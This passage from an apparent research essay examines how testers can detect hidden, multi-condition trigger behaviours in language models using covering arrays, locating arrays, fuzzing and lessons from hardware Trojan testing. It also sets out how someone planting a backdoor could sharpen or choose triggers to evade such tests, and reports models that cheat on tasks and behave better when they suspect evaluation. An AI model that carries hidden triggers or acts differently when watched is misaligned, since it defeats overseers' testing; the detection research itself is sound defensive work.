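Prompts that meet only some of the conditions may trigger the behaviour now but stop doing so after more training. Early in its training, the Harry Potter model built by Haselhorst and colleagues misfired on a significant share of prompts that should not have triggered it, but it later became reliable. Someone planting a behaviour can keep testing these near misses and training on the failures until none are left.

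Safety training can have the same effect by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, who found that adversarial training made backdoors harder to detect. In adversarial training, developers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model to answer them properly. If those prompts are near misses, the developers supply the counter-examples that the planter left out.

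Counter-examples may prevent false triggering only on the kinds of near miss they contain, as the misplaced words showed in the experiment by Huang and colleagues. Further training can also weaken the behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of harmless chat. After that, misaligned answers were very rare on ordinary questions and about ten times as common, at 0.41%, when the prompt asked for an answer in the form of code. The behaviour now depended mostly on this cue, but even a tester who knew the cue would need about 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing a misaligned one. In *MetaBackdoor*, fine-tuning on an unrelated task cut the success rate of a length trigger to about 40%.

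Sharpening is therefore a serious objection when someone has planted the behaviour deliberately and can check it before release. It is a weaker objection for unintended behaviours, because further training removes only the near misses that happen to turn up.

### How much a leak helps a random search

Suppose that prompts with exactly one condition missing set off the behaviour with probability *q*, and that prompts with more conditions missing never do. Any of the t conditions can be the missing one, and its factor can then take any of v − 1 other values. Random sampling therefore produces t × (v − 1) of these near misses for every full match, and the leak multiplies the chance of seeing the behaviour by

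1 + t(v − 1)q

In the running example there are 12 such near misses for each full match. If q is 10%, the behaviour appears 2.2 times as often, and the tester needs 169 prompts instead of 373. If q is 43%, as for "James" alone, 60 prompts are enough. With six conditions there are 24 near misses for each match, so a 10% leak reduces the number of prompts from 46,807 to about 13,800. The leak saves a larger share of the prompts when there are more conditions, but each added condition still multiplies the number needed by more than four.

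A very small leak does little to help a random search find the behaviour. Wang and Mannby saw no insecure code in 108 near-miss prompts, so by the rule of three the leak could be as high as 2.8%. For two conditions with five values each, a leak of that size would make the behaviour only 22% more common in a random search.

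## Pairwise testing and covering arrays

When a trigger gives no partial signal, the tester can only choose which combinations to try. Random prompts repeat some combinations and miss others. A *covering array* is a list of tests in which, for any *t* factors, every combination of their settings appears at least once. When *t* is 2, testers call the method *pairwise testing*.

### Four tests instead of eight

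Suppose the assistant had only three factors, with two values each. Trying every setting would take eight prompts, but four are enough to include every pair of values:

| Test | Language | User | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | patient | calculator |
| 2 | English | doctor | spreadsheet |
| 3 | French | patient | spreadsheet |
| 4 | French | doctor | calculator |

Any two columns contain all four of their possible settings. This takes at least four tests, because each test shows only one setting of the two factors. In general, an array needs at least vᵗ tests, since any *t* factors have that many settings.

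The four tests include French with a doctor, French with a spreadsheet, and a doctor with a spreadsheet, but no test combines all three. The hidden behaviour in the running example has order 3, so the assistant would pass every test.

When every factor is on-off, the minimum number of tests needed to cover every pair of settings is known exactly. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule that N tests are enough for up to C(N − 1, N/2) factors, with N/2 rounded up. Four tests handle three factors, five handle four, and six handle ten, even though ten factors have 1,024 possible combinations. Exact minimums are known for only a few other cases, according to Grömping (2026) in *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables*. For the rest, testers have to rely on upper and lower limits.

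### How many tests an array needs

An upper limit comes from random tests. Sarkar and Colbourn (2016), in *Upper bounds on the size of covering arrays*, set out the standard proof. By the formula for random sampling, N tests all miss a particular t-way combination with probability (1 − v⁻ᵗ)ᴺ. There are C(k, t) × vᵗ combinations, so the average number that N random tests miss is

C(k, t) × vᵗ × (1 − v⁻ᵗ)ᴺ

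Suppose N is large enough to bring this average below 1. The number that any actual list misses is a whole number, so at least one list must miss none, and that list is a covering array. Solving for N shows that an array exists with about

ln(C(k, t) × vᵗ) / −ln(1 − v⁻ᵗ)

tests. For the running example, this gives at most about 208 tests for all pairs, 1,478 for all triples and 316,000 for all six-way combinations.

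The limit grows slowly with the number of factors, because that number appears only inside a logarithm. Increasing the factors from 20 to 200 raises the limit from 208 to 322 for pairs and from 1,478 to about 2,360 for triples. By contrast, each extra condition multiplies the limit by about six.

Sarkar and Colbourn also lower the limit by stopping the random draws early and then writing one test for each combination still missing. In the running example, 877 random tests can leave about 124 triples uncovered, for a total of about 1,000 tests. The same method lowers the six-way limit to about 181,000.

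For low orders, algebra gives much smaller arrays. Grömping describes a construction by Bose from 1938 that covers all pairs of up to six five-valued factors in 25 tests, and one by Bush from 1952 that covers all triples of up to six in 125. Both use the fewest tests possible. Neither can handle twenty factors directly, but a tester can cover all pairs of twenty factors in 50 tests by using Bose's array twice. She places each factor on its own square of a 5 × 5 grid. In the first 25 tests, she assigns one array column to each grid row, and all the factors in that row share it. In the second 25, she does the same for each grid column. Any two factors are in different rows or different columns of the grid, so at least one of the two sets of tests covers all 25 combinations of their values.

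For triples, she runs Bush's 125 tests four times, grouping the factors by row, by column and by each of the two diagonal directions (diagonals wrap around the edges of the grid). Any two factors share a group in at most one of the four runs. A triple contains three pairs, so at most three runs put two of its factors in the same group, and at least one run covers the triple completely.

| Conditions | Minimum possible | Limit from random tests | Limit from a better construction |
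|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 208 | 50 (grid) |
| 3 | 125 | 1,478 | 500 (grid) |
| 4 | 625 | 9,300 | 5,900 (random, then filled in) |
| 5 | 3,125 | 55,300 | 33,300 (random, then filled in) |
| 6 | 15,625 | 316,000 | 181,000 (random, then filled in) |

Software tools also need far fewer tests than the random limit. The *Table for CA(4,k,6)* from NIST, the American standards institute, lists an array that covers all four-way combinations of 20 six-valued factors in 6,015 tests. The random limit here is about 20,300 and the minimum is 1,296. In *Two-stage algorithms for covering array construction* (2016), Sarkar and Colbourn built a six-way array of 197,825 tests for 31 five-valued factors, compared with a random limit of about 362,000.

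### Building an array one factor at a time

Most tools build arrays greedily, taking whatever step covers the most new combinations. A program called AETG adds one test at a time. The IPO family of algorithms, which NIST's tool ACTS uses, adds one factor at a time, then adds any extra tests the new factor needs.

For example, IPO can add a fourth factor to the table above, the length of the request, which can be short or long. The algorithm goes down the table and picks a length for each test.

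1. Test 1 gets "short". Either value would add three new pairs.
2. Test 2 gets "long", which adds three new pairs. "Short" would add only two, because test 1 already pairs English with short.
3. For test 3, both values add two new pairs. Say the algorithm picks "long".
4. Test 4 gets "short", which adds two new pairs, French with short and doctor with short. "Long" would add only one.

Two pairs are still missing: a spreadsheet with a short request and a calculator with a long request. No single test can contain both, so the algorithm adds two tests and finishes with six.

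The minimum for four on-off factors is five tests. The algorithm would have reached it by choosing "long" for test 4, the worse choice at that step. The only missing pairs would then have been a short request with each of French, doctor and spreadsheet, and one more test could have covered all three. Greedy tools therefore tend to produce arrays somewhat larger than necessary. They also need a lot of memory at high orders, since many of them record every combination. Sarkar and Colbourn give the example of 54 three-valued factors, which have 18.8 billion six-way combinations.

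### Combinations that cannot occur

Suppose the French version of the assistant has no spreadsheet tool, which makes test 3 in the original table impossible. If the tester deletes that test, she also loses two pairs that no other test covers, French with a patient and a patient with a spreadsheet. She has to replace it with two tests, a French patient with a calculator and an English patient with a spreadsheet. This restriction reduces the possible prompts from eight to six but raises the minimum number of tests from four to five.

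Rules can also together exclude a pair that no single rule excludes. If the spreadsheet requires a paid account and French users cannot buy one, then French with a spreadsheet is impossible. A program that overlooks this will search for a test that does not exist. Serra and colleagues derive all such implied rules before they build the array. They also note that once some pairs are impossible, finding the smallest array is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Many tools therefore build an array as if there were no rules and repair it afterwards. Small systems remain easy. Qin and colleagues describe one with 34 valid inputs, for which nine tests cover every valid pair.

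### What the array adds to random testing

For a tester looking for one hidden trigger, a covering array is only somewhat better than the same number of random prompts. The 50-test array is certain to include a given trigger of order 2, while 50 random prompts have an 87% chance of including it. For a trigger of order 3, the 500-test array is again certain to include it, and 500 random prompts have a 98% chance. Sarkar and Colbourn compared a greedy array with random tests and found that the first thousand tests covered about as many combinations either way. The greedy array did better only later, when few combinations remained uncovered, so a tester who has to stop early loses most of the benefit.

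The array is more useful than random prompts when neither finds the behaviour. A clean run of the array lets the tester rule out every listed combination of up to three conditions. If she runs 500 random prompts instead, about 2,600 triples remain untried, and she does not know which ones unless she checks.

That conclusion depends on the assumptions of the running example. The array covers only the factors and values on the tester's list, and it may include a given combination only once. If the right combination elicits the behaviour only one time in five, the tester would have to run the whole array 14 times to reduce the chance of a miss to below 5%.

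For triggers above order *t*, the array guarantees nothing. The case for using one therefore depends on how many conditions real faults need.

### How many conditions real faults need

*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA system for storing and processing scientific data. It compared them with earlier studies, including the study of medical-device recalls, where nearly every fault needed at most two conditions. More than 70% of the failures in the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server needed only one or two conditions, and none needed more than six. Pairwise testing of the planning software for NASA's Deep Space 1 probe found over 80% of the bugs in two categories but only about half of those in the engine and the interface.

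Across all the software the researchers reviewed, most failures needed only one condition and none needed more than six. Sarkar and Colbourn summarise this line of research as showing that tests of all pairs would detect 70% of faults, tests of all triples 90%, and six-way tests all of them. The exact shares are uncertain because some browser and server reports did not make clear which conditions mattered. The researchers who reviewed those reports counted doubtful conditions as necessary, so a few failures may have needed fewer conditions than recorded.

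NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the "interaction rule" and describes testing up to four- to six-way combinations as "effectively exhaustive", though not guaranteed to find every defect. If no fault needs more than six conditions, a test of all six-way combinations will trigger every fault. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know in advance how many conditions a fault might need. They advise looking at similar systems and leaving a margin, for example by testing five-way combinations where past failures never needed more than four conditions. They also restrict the argument to software that has few values per input and does not depend on complex sequences of events. A chat model fits that description only after a good deal of simplification.

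Error reports also omit faults that nobody has noticed. NIST partly addresses this by citing several studies in which four- to six-way tests found every fault that exhaustive testing found. Exhaustive testing reveals faults of any order, so these studies could not have missed rare ones. But exhaustive testing is possible only for systems with few possible inputs, which have less room for high-order faults than a system with 20 or 80 factors.

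### What ordinary test suites cover

Test suites that people write for other purposes usually leave many combinations out. NIST's *Combinatorial coverage examples* (2016) gives the share of combinations that appear in existing suites, none of which came from a covering-array tool:

| Test suite | Pairs | Triples | Four-way | Five-way | Six-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft system | 100% | 100% | 99% | 70% | – |
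| Spacecraft component control | 96% | 92% | 82% | 66% | 47% |
| Spacecraft control | 94% | 83% | 67% | 54% | – |
| Train control | 83% | 55% | 32% | 18% | 10% |
| Four Java libraries | 50–69% | 25–44% | – | – | – |
| Six data-analytics suites | 12–65% | 1–39% | – | – | – |

Engineers had carefully designed the spacecraft control suite to check normal operation, performance and various faults. It had 7,489 tests over 82 variables, but Kuhn reports that they covered every combination of settings for only 82% of the pairs of variables.

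Random settings would have done better on this measure. Most of the 82 variables had two values and none had more than six, so even the rarest five-way combination would appear on average in one of every 1,152 random tests. A set of 7,489 random tests would have at least a 99.8% chance of including any given five-way combination, whereas the engineers' suite covered only 54% of them. Some of the missing combinations may have been impossible, and random settings would have been poor at checking normal operation. But the comparison suggests that a large suite of sensible hand-written tests can be weak evidence against behaviours that depend on several conditions at once, because people keep returning to the same few situations.

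### When someone chooses the conditions

The failure studies describe accidents. Someone who plants a behaviour can read the same studies and choose a trigger of order 7.

Adding a seventh condition, one more than the six-way array is guaranteed to cover, does not hide the trigger very well. The array's 181,000 tests start with about 165,000 random ones. A given seven-way combination appears in one random test out of 78,125 on average, so the random tests alone have an 88% chance of including it. That chance falls to about 34% for eight conditions, 8% for nine and 2% for ten, so someone planting a trigger carefully would use nine or ten.

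A planter who knows which array the tester will use can do better. Grömping, in *Covering Arrays for Practitioners*, counts 21,964 ready-made arrays in NIST's public library. If a tester uses one of them unchanged, the planter can look up a seven-way combination that it lacks. The tester can prevent this by secretly shuffling the factors and values, which keeps the coverage guarantee but stops the planter from predicting the gaps. Serra and colleagues prove, for on-off factors, that an array covering every pair of settings still does so after someone reorders its columns or swaps the two values of a factor. The same is true for groups of any size *t* and factors with any number of values, because the array already contains every setting of every group of *t* columns.

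### Malicious circuits

Chip testers already face an adversary who chooses the conditions. A *hardware Trojan* is a small malicious circuit that the adversary adds to a chip during design or manufacture. It stays inactive until a particular pattern appears, for example on certain input wires, and then disrupts or weakens the chip.

*Efficient Triggering of Trojan Hardware Logic* (Voyiatzis, Stefanidis and Kitsos, 2016) tested covering arrays against Trojans in a simulated chip for AES, a standard encryption method. The tester controls 128 input bits, and the attacker picks a few of them and the values that trigger the Trojan. If the attacker picks eight bits, there are 366 trillion possible patterns, and an array of 17,544 tests includes all of them. The table compares the arrays with random test suites of the same size.

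| Bits in the trigger | Possible patterns | Tests in the array | Patterns in a random suite of that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32,512 | 11 | 94.92% |
| 3 | 2.7 million | 37 | 99.20% |
| 4 | 171 million | 112 | 99.92% |
| 5 | 8.5 billion | 252 | 99.96% |
| 6 | 347 billion | 720 | 99.998% |
| 8 | 366 trillion | 17,544 | not counted |

The array for pairs is as small as possible, since by the rule for on-off factors ten tests can handle only 126 bits.

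In the experiments, an array whose order matched the length of the trigger always activated the Trojan. The eight-way array activated each eight-bit Trojan between 43 and 272 times. Smaller arrays often worked too. The six-way array, with 720 tests, activated every eight-bit Trojan it was tried on, typically several times. Chance explains most of this, because a random test matches an eight-bit pattern once in 256 tries on average, or about three times in 720. Random suites also activated the Trojans about as often as the arrays did. Voyiatzis and colleagues still prefer the arrays, because the random suite for six bits missed about 4.3 million patterns, and an attacker could use any of those as a trigger.

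Their method assumes that the attacker uses few input bits, because a longer trigger needs more gates, and beyond some size ordinary chip testing can detect the extra circuitry. *Combinatorial Methods Enable the Detection and Location of Hardware Trojan Horses* (Simos, Kampel and Kitsos, 2022) likewise proposes covering arrays for short triggers and established hardware tests for longer ones. Planting a long trigger in a language model requires counter-examples during training instead, and these don't make the finished model bigger.

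The circuit problem is easier in two other ways. Each condition has only two possible values, so eight conditions give 256 settings, compared with 390,625 if each had five. Testers can also detect any difference by comparing every output with that of a trusted version of AES, but no such reference exists for a chat model's answers.

Attackers can make the circuit problem harder by connecting the trigger to signals inside the chip instead of its inputs. *MERO*, a paper on a rival method, estimates that a circuit with only 451 gates allows about a billion such triggers with up to four signals. The tester cannot set these signals directly, so an array that covers combinations of inputs may not cover combinations of the signals. Someone testing a language model has much the same problem when the decisive factor is missing from the list. Methods like *MERO*'s direct the tests towards signals that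 are rarely active, on the theory that an attacker would choose those. Voyiatzis and colleagues object that an attacker can also build a rare trigger by combining several signals that are each common.

### Finding which conditions were responsible

A hit shows that something in the prompt set off the behaviour, but not which part. In the running example, a failing prompt has 20 values, any of which could have contributed.

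The simplest way to identify the trigger is to reset one factor at a time. The tester changes the language from French and reruns the prompt, then restores French and changes the user's role, and continues through all 20 factors. The false figure disappears only when the tester changes the language, the user's role or the tool. These tests take 20 prompts beyond the initial search, which may have taken hundreds.

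When there are many factors, resetting them in groups is faster. The tester first needs a prompt that differs from the failing one in every factor and gives a correct answer. She then copies the first half of its values into the failing prompt. If the false figure remains, none of those factors matters. If it disappears, at least one of them matters, and she tries a smaller group. She keeps halving the range until she finds one responsible factor, then keeps that one fixed and looks for the next. With 200 factors and three conditions, this takes at most 27 tests instead of 200.

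Both methods need more tests when the elicitation probability is low, because the model may then answer correctly by chance even when the trigger is present. Suppose the probability is again one in five. After each reset, the tester has to repeat the prompt until the false figure comes back or she is confident that it won't. To have a 95% chance of not wrongly blaming any of the 17 irrelevant factors, she needs to allow up to 26 repeats for each. Most resets need far fewer, because the false figure usually returns within a few answers, so the total is about 160 tests on average. A new value can also mislead her if it completes a different trigger.

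Sometimes the tester can identify the trigger from the original results. If the tester runs 1,000 random prompts without stopping at the first failure, about eight will produce the false figure. All eight will be in French, from a doctor and with a spreadsheet. The chance that any other given factor has the same value in all eight is 1 in 78,125, so comparing the failing prompts will almost certainly reveal the trigger.

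A small covering array may not have enough tests to identify the trigger. If only test 4 in the four-test table failed, the cause could be a French-speaking doctor, French with a calculator, or a doctor with a calculator, since none of these pairs appears in any other test. A *locating array* includes enough tests that no two possible triggers appear in exactly the same set of them, so the list of failed tests identifies the trigger without any follow-up.

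In *Locating Hardware Trojans Using Combinatorial Testing for Cryptographic Circuits*, Kampel, Kitsos and Simos (2022) could identify any trigger of up to eight bits in an AES circuit this way. Their method uses only the list of tests and their results, and the calculation takes almost no time. It is guaranteed to work only under specific assumptions, including a limit on the trigger's length.

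## Turning prompts into a test grid

Each row of a covering array is only a list of settings, such as French, doctor, spreadsheet, question about doses, short request. To run the array on a language model, the tester has to choose the factors, divide them into values, write a prompt for each row and check that the prompt matches the row. She then has to sample enough answers and judge them. A mistake at any of these steps can undo the array's guarantee.

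### Choosing factors and values

*STELLAR* (2026), which describes a tool for testing applications built on language models, gives a worked example of a factor list. The tool describes each prompt by its content, style and any perturbations (small disturbances to the text). For a car's navigation assistant, the content factors included venue type, price, parking and cuisine, and the style factors included politeness and slang. The researchers chose the style factors by reading real users' requests and talking to experts at BMW, and divided each style and perturbation factor into three to five categories. A covering array needs the same kind of list, although this tool searches for bad answers rather than trying to cover every combination.

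The list also determines the order of a fault. Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, tested models that answer questions about pictures. They used five kinds of change to the picture, such as blur, and five to the question, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. A tester could treat this as two factors with 20 values each, which takes 400 tests to cover all pairs. Treating the kind and strength of each change as separate factors gives four factors and takes only 25 tests. But a failure that needs a particular strength of blur and a particular strength of typing error has order 2 in the first grid and order 4 in the second, so the 25 tests can miss it.

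The tester can set some values exactly, such as whether the assistant has a spreadsheet tool. Others exist only in the prompt's wording. For example, a prompt can state that the user is a doctor or suggest it through vocabulary, and the behaviour may appear in only one of these cases.

The tester must also decide which combinations of features make sense. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026), which extends STELLAR, set no rules about which features could be combined in its safety tests because the researchers saw no clear conflicts between them. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026) builds test cases for AI agents from several components and takes the pattern of success rates as evidence that the combinations were compatible. But a successful attack shows only that the test ran, not that the prompt had all its intended features.

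### Writing prompts that fit the row

In *Applying Pairwise Combinatorial Testing to Large Language Model Testing*, an early attempt to use combinatorial testing on language models, Garn, Kampel and Leithner (2023) edited existing prompts instead of inventing new ones. They treated each word of a sentence as a factor and its synonyms as the values, then used pairwise test sets to produce new versions of questions from BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions. They gave these to two models, T5 and LLaMA, and took the known answer to the original question as the right answer to every version. This assumes that synonyms preserve the meaning, which they don't always do. If "Is it illegal to run a red light?" becomes "Is it illegal to operate a red lamp?", a changed answer comes from a fault in the test rather than the model.

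Wan and Wang guarded against this by never editing negations, question words, words for quantity or direction, or anything containing a digit. Two annotators then checked 300 edited questions and found that all had kept their meaning.

Some of Wan and Wang's edits had the opposite problem and changed nothing, for example because a short question had no word that the random typing error could alter. Only 384,069 of the nominal 661,500 inputs for each model were distinct. Wan and Wang compared the actual inputs; counting rows would have overstated the number of different tests by more than 70%.

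Testers need to check that each prompt written from scratch conveys every value in its row of the grid. If an AI model writes the prompts and conveys each condition correctly 90% of the time, only 73% of the prompts that should contain all three conditions of the running example will do so. A second model can label each prompt without seeing its row, and the tester can rewrite any prompt whose labels don't match the row. The second model will make mistakes too, and may make some of the same ones as the first.

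### Sampling and judging the answers

If the elicitation probability is 30%, the tester needs nine answers per test for at least a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour, because the chance that all nine look normal is 0.7⁹, or 4%. The 50-test array for pairs then takes 450 answers, and the 500-test array for triples takes 4,500. At 10%, each test needs 29.

Collecting nine answers to the same prompt does not help if the prompt is badly written. If 27% of prompts lack one of their intended conditions, a combination that appears in only one row has about a 30% chance of going unnoticed, almost entirely because of badly written prompts. Writing a new prompt for each answer solves this, although the tester then needs 13 prompts instead of nine.

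She can gain more by shuffling the array's factors and values before each run, so that each triple appears with different settings of the other 17 factors. Repeating one 500-test array covers at most 500 of the 625 settings of any four factors, while nine shuffled versions would leave very few four-way combinations untested.

Judging adds its own errors. If the judge misses a fifth of the false figures, an elicitation probability of 30% falls to 24%, and the tester needs 11 answers per prompt instead of nine. False alarms are a bigger problem. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of normal answers would raise about 45 false alarms in 4,500, whereas the real trigger would produce about 11 hits on average. The tester can tell them apart by looking for rows with at least two flagged answers out of nine. A row that meets the conditions has an 80% chance of producing two, while chance alone would produce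 fewer than two such rows in the whole array. This works only if the judge's errors are independent. A judge that misreads one French abbreviation may flag all nine answers to the same prompt.

### Answer orderings in multiple-choice tests

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues (2025) built a test grid by reordering the options in multiple-choice questions, without changing any wording, to see whether GPT-3.5 Turbo changed its answers. Four options have 24 possible orders, but a *sequence covering array* needs only six lists to include every order of any three options. Six is the minimum because three options have six possible orders, and each list can show only one of them.

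They took 1,465 questions in eight subjects from MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark, and asked each with its answer options in the original order and in the six others. The model answered 46% of the questions inconsistently at least once, and the share ranged from 21% in marketing to 98% in algebra. For four of the subjects, they also tried all 23 alternative orders. Depending on the subject, the six orders were enough to find between 78% and 100% of the inconsistently answered questions found with all 23.

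These figures probably overstate the effect of order. The researchers noticed that the model sometimes changed its answer even when the order stayed the same, so some of the inconsistencies are random variation. They suggest testing each order more than once in future. In algebra, the model got only 21% of the original questions right, slightly worse than guessing, and a model that guesses will almost never give the same answer seven times. The researchers also did not compare the array with six random orders, so the result doesn't show how much the array contributed.

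### Pairwise arrays on picture questions

*M3-Test* comes closer to a fair test of pairwise arrays, because Wan and Wang ran the whole grid and could check what any smaller set of tests would have missed. They gave 1,500 questions to four open-weight models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters. Each question appeared once unchanged, 40 times with a change to only the picture or only the text, and 400 times with changes to both, for about 2.6 million answers in total.

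They then looked at the questions a model answered correctly in all 41 cases without a joint change. The two Qwen models got 26% and 29% of these questions wrong under at least one joint change, even though they failed fewer than 0.6% of the individual joint tests. In one example, light blurring and a few altered letters each left the answer as "black", but together they changed it to "brown".

The table shows what share of the vulnerable questions each method would have found with 25 joint tests per question.

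| Method | BLIP-2 | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random combinations | 46% | 40% | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise array (average of 64) | 51% | 55% | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 61% | 68% | 65% | 68% |
| Combinations that most often failed in other models | 66% | 79% | 80% | 80% |

The array beat random testing by 6 to 15 percentage points. It pairs every kind of picture change with every kind of text change, whereas 25 random tests miss about a third of those pairings. But starting with the strongest changes worked better than even the best of the 64 arrays, and choosing tests based on past failures in other models worked better still. Both methods rely on outside knowledge about where failures are likely. Heavy blurring tends to cause more errors than light blurring, and similar models tend to fail in similar places. Neither fact would help much with a planted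 trigger, which doesn't have to involve an extreme value and may exist in only one model.

Random variation and bad judging explain only a small part of the failures. When Wan and Wang reran the Qwen cases, about 90% of the failures failed again, while fewer than 1% of the matched passing cases failed. They also manually reviewed 71 failures and confirmed 57 as valid. It is less clear that the failures depend on joint conditions in the strict sense. In some, the blur and the altered letters may each bring the model closer to an error until their combined effect causes one.

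### Predicting combinations from smaller tests

Another way to run fewer tests is to try only the simpler combinations and predict the results of the rest. In *TESTIFAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) did this with four image tasks and one language task. For the language task, they gave the model RoBERTa 1,000 pairs of questions and asked whether the two questions in each pair meant the same thing. They edited the text with synonyms, typing errors, contractions and punctuation changes, at strengths from zero to five edits.

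If the changes act independently, multiplying a model's accuracy under each change predicts its accuracy under all of them. A model that is right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time under three separate changes should be right 50.4% of the time under all three. Because changes can interact, Arif and colleagues trained a second, much simpler model on the results of every test with one or two changes. Three kinds of change gave 216 combinations, of which they ran 91 and predicted the other 125. For groups of combinations, the predicted accuracy was on average within 7 percentage points of the true figure, though the error reached 10.9 points on one task when all three changes were strong. The method used 60 to 80% fewer model runs than testing every combination.

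Predicting from smaller tests works for average accuracy, which usually falls gradually as changes accumulate. But if a behaviour appears only when three conditions are all met, tests with one or two changes show no sign of it, so the method would predict that nothing happens. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that the method can be wrong when smaller tests don't reveal a higher-order effect, and they recommend adding some three-way tests where testers suspect one.

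Their way of choosing tests is also poorly suited to finding triggers. Suppose a tester in the running example starts from an English-speaking patient with a calculator and changes at most two of the 20 factors in each prompt. She can write 3,121 different prompts this way, but none will combine French, a doctor and a spreadsheet. A random set of 373 prompts has a 95% chance of including that combination.

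### Coverage of existing red-team prompts

Kuhn and colleagues could measure how many t-way combinations a spacecraft's test suite covered because each test was a list of settings. No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have made the same measurement for a set of red-teaming prompts.

Two papers measure other kinds of coverage. *RACC* (2026) evaluates sets of jailbreak prompts (prompts meant to get past a model's refusals) by the safety-related concepts they activate inside the model. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) audits safety tests for AI agents. An AI model describes unsafe patterns of tool use in general terms, then turns each description into a concrete test. This reveals patterns missing from existing benchmarks. Neither paper shows how many pairs or triples of features a set of prompts contains.

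Someone could make the measurement by labelling every prompt in a public collection with its value for each factor and counting the combinations. The collection's size limits how many combinations it can cover. With 20 five-valued factors, 520 prompts (the size of AdvBench) could in principle cover every three-way combination, but at most 83% of four-way combinations, 17% of five-way and 3% of six-way. A collection written entirely in English would cover far fewer, because it would miss every combination that includes another language.

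### Values that are too coarse and factors nobody listed

A full grid can still miss a behaviour if one of its values is too broad. Suppose the false figure appears only when the doctor is a surgeon, and a tenth of the prompts labelled "doctor" come from surgeons. On average, four prompts in a 500-test array combine French, a doctor and a spreadsheet, and there is only a 34% chance that at least one of those four comes from a surgeon. The tester could use narrower values, but going from five values per factor to ten raises the minimum number of tests needed to cover every triple from 125 to 1,000.

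*M3-Test* has a real example of this. Wan and Wang generated each strength of change separately, so a stronger set of typing errors might fall on different letters from a weaker one. Of the Qwen questions that passed every single-change test and all 25 combinations of the strongest changes, between 11% and 14% still failed elsewhere in the grid. For Qwen2.5-VL, combining the strongest picture change with the second-strongest text change exposed more than half of the failing questions that the maximum-strength tests had missed.

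A factor on the tester's list can include another factor that isn't listed. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) tested 25 personas, using three methods of giving a model its persona. Two of the methods gave different results about which personas made a model easier to attack. A tester who lists the persona as a factor but always uses the same method has left the method out of the grid. Rigid templates make this worse because they hold every unlisted factor constant. If an AI model writes each prompt freely, some unlisted factors will at least vary by accident.

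### The model's belief that nobody is testing it

A tester cannot directly set some conditions, even when she knows about them. The most important is the model's belief about whether it is being tested. A behaviour that appears only when the model thinks it is in real use has this extra condition, which the tester can influence only through the prompt.

Current models often act on such beliefs. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes figures from automated audits in Anthropic's system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators examined the model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the activity linked an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema points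 out, the card includes little about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

One experiment suggests that the change can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line reduced cheating by the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covers one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results tentative. It also shows that a tester can easily make a model believe that it is in a test. Convincing it that it is not in a test is harder, because adding "this is not a test" to the prompt may itself look suspicious.

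How much this matters depends on what makes the model believe it is being tested. If the model suspected a test in a random 43% of answers and behaved well whenever it did, an elicitation probability of 30% would fall to about 17%. The tester would then need 16 answers per row instead of nine, which is manageable. But if the model recognises something that all the test prompts share, it will behave well every time and extra samples will not help. Prompts made from a grid may be especially easy to recognise, since they combine features that rarely occur together in real use. Replaying real conversations makes the test look more natural, but the tester can't control which combinations appear.

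OpenAI added a related warning to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it. According to the revised card, the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and readers should interpret that absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

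## Fuzzing and the use of partial progress

A tester who uses a covering array writes all the prompts before seeing any answers. *Fuzzing*, a standard way of finding security bugs in ordinary software, uses the result of each test to choose later ones. It runs a program on huge numbers of slightly altered inputs and builds on the ones that get further than before. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, report that Google had used it on more than 25,000 machines since December 2016 and had found about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser and 11,000 in open-source projects. The method needs visible partial progress, and a strict trigger gives no sign when only some of its conditions are met.

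### The fuzzing loop

In *coverage-guided* fuzzing, progress means reaching code that no earlier input reached. The tester adds a few recording instructions to the program, so that every run leaves a record of which parts ran. Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury (2017), in *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain*, describe the loop that follows:

1. The fuzzer takes an input from a queue. At first the queue holds a few samples from the tester, such as valid image files.
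2. It makes altered copies of that input, for example by flipping a bit or deleting a block.
3. It runs the program on each copy and saves any copy that causes a crash.
4. It adds a copy to the queue if the copy reached new code, discards the others, and starts again.

AFL, one of the most popular fuzzers, records each jump from one block of code to another and roughly how often it happens. An input that makes a jump twice instead of once counts as new, but one that makes it 102 times instead of 101 does not, because otherwise the queue would fill with inputs that barely differ.

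### A check on four characters

The standard example is a program that takes four characters and crashes only on "bad!". It checks the characters in order, moving to the next only if the current one matches. This is a fault of order 4. Each character has 256 possible values, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible inputs, and blind guessing takes that many tries on average.

A fuzzer needs far fewer guesses. The first input that starts with "b" is also the first to reach the second check, so the fuzzer keeps it and then only has to find the "a" to reach the third. If it works through the four positions in order and tries every character in each, it needs at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 guesses.

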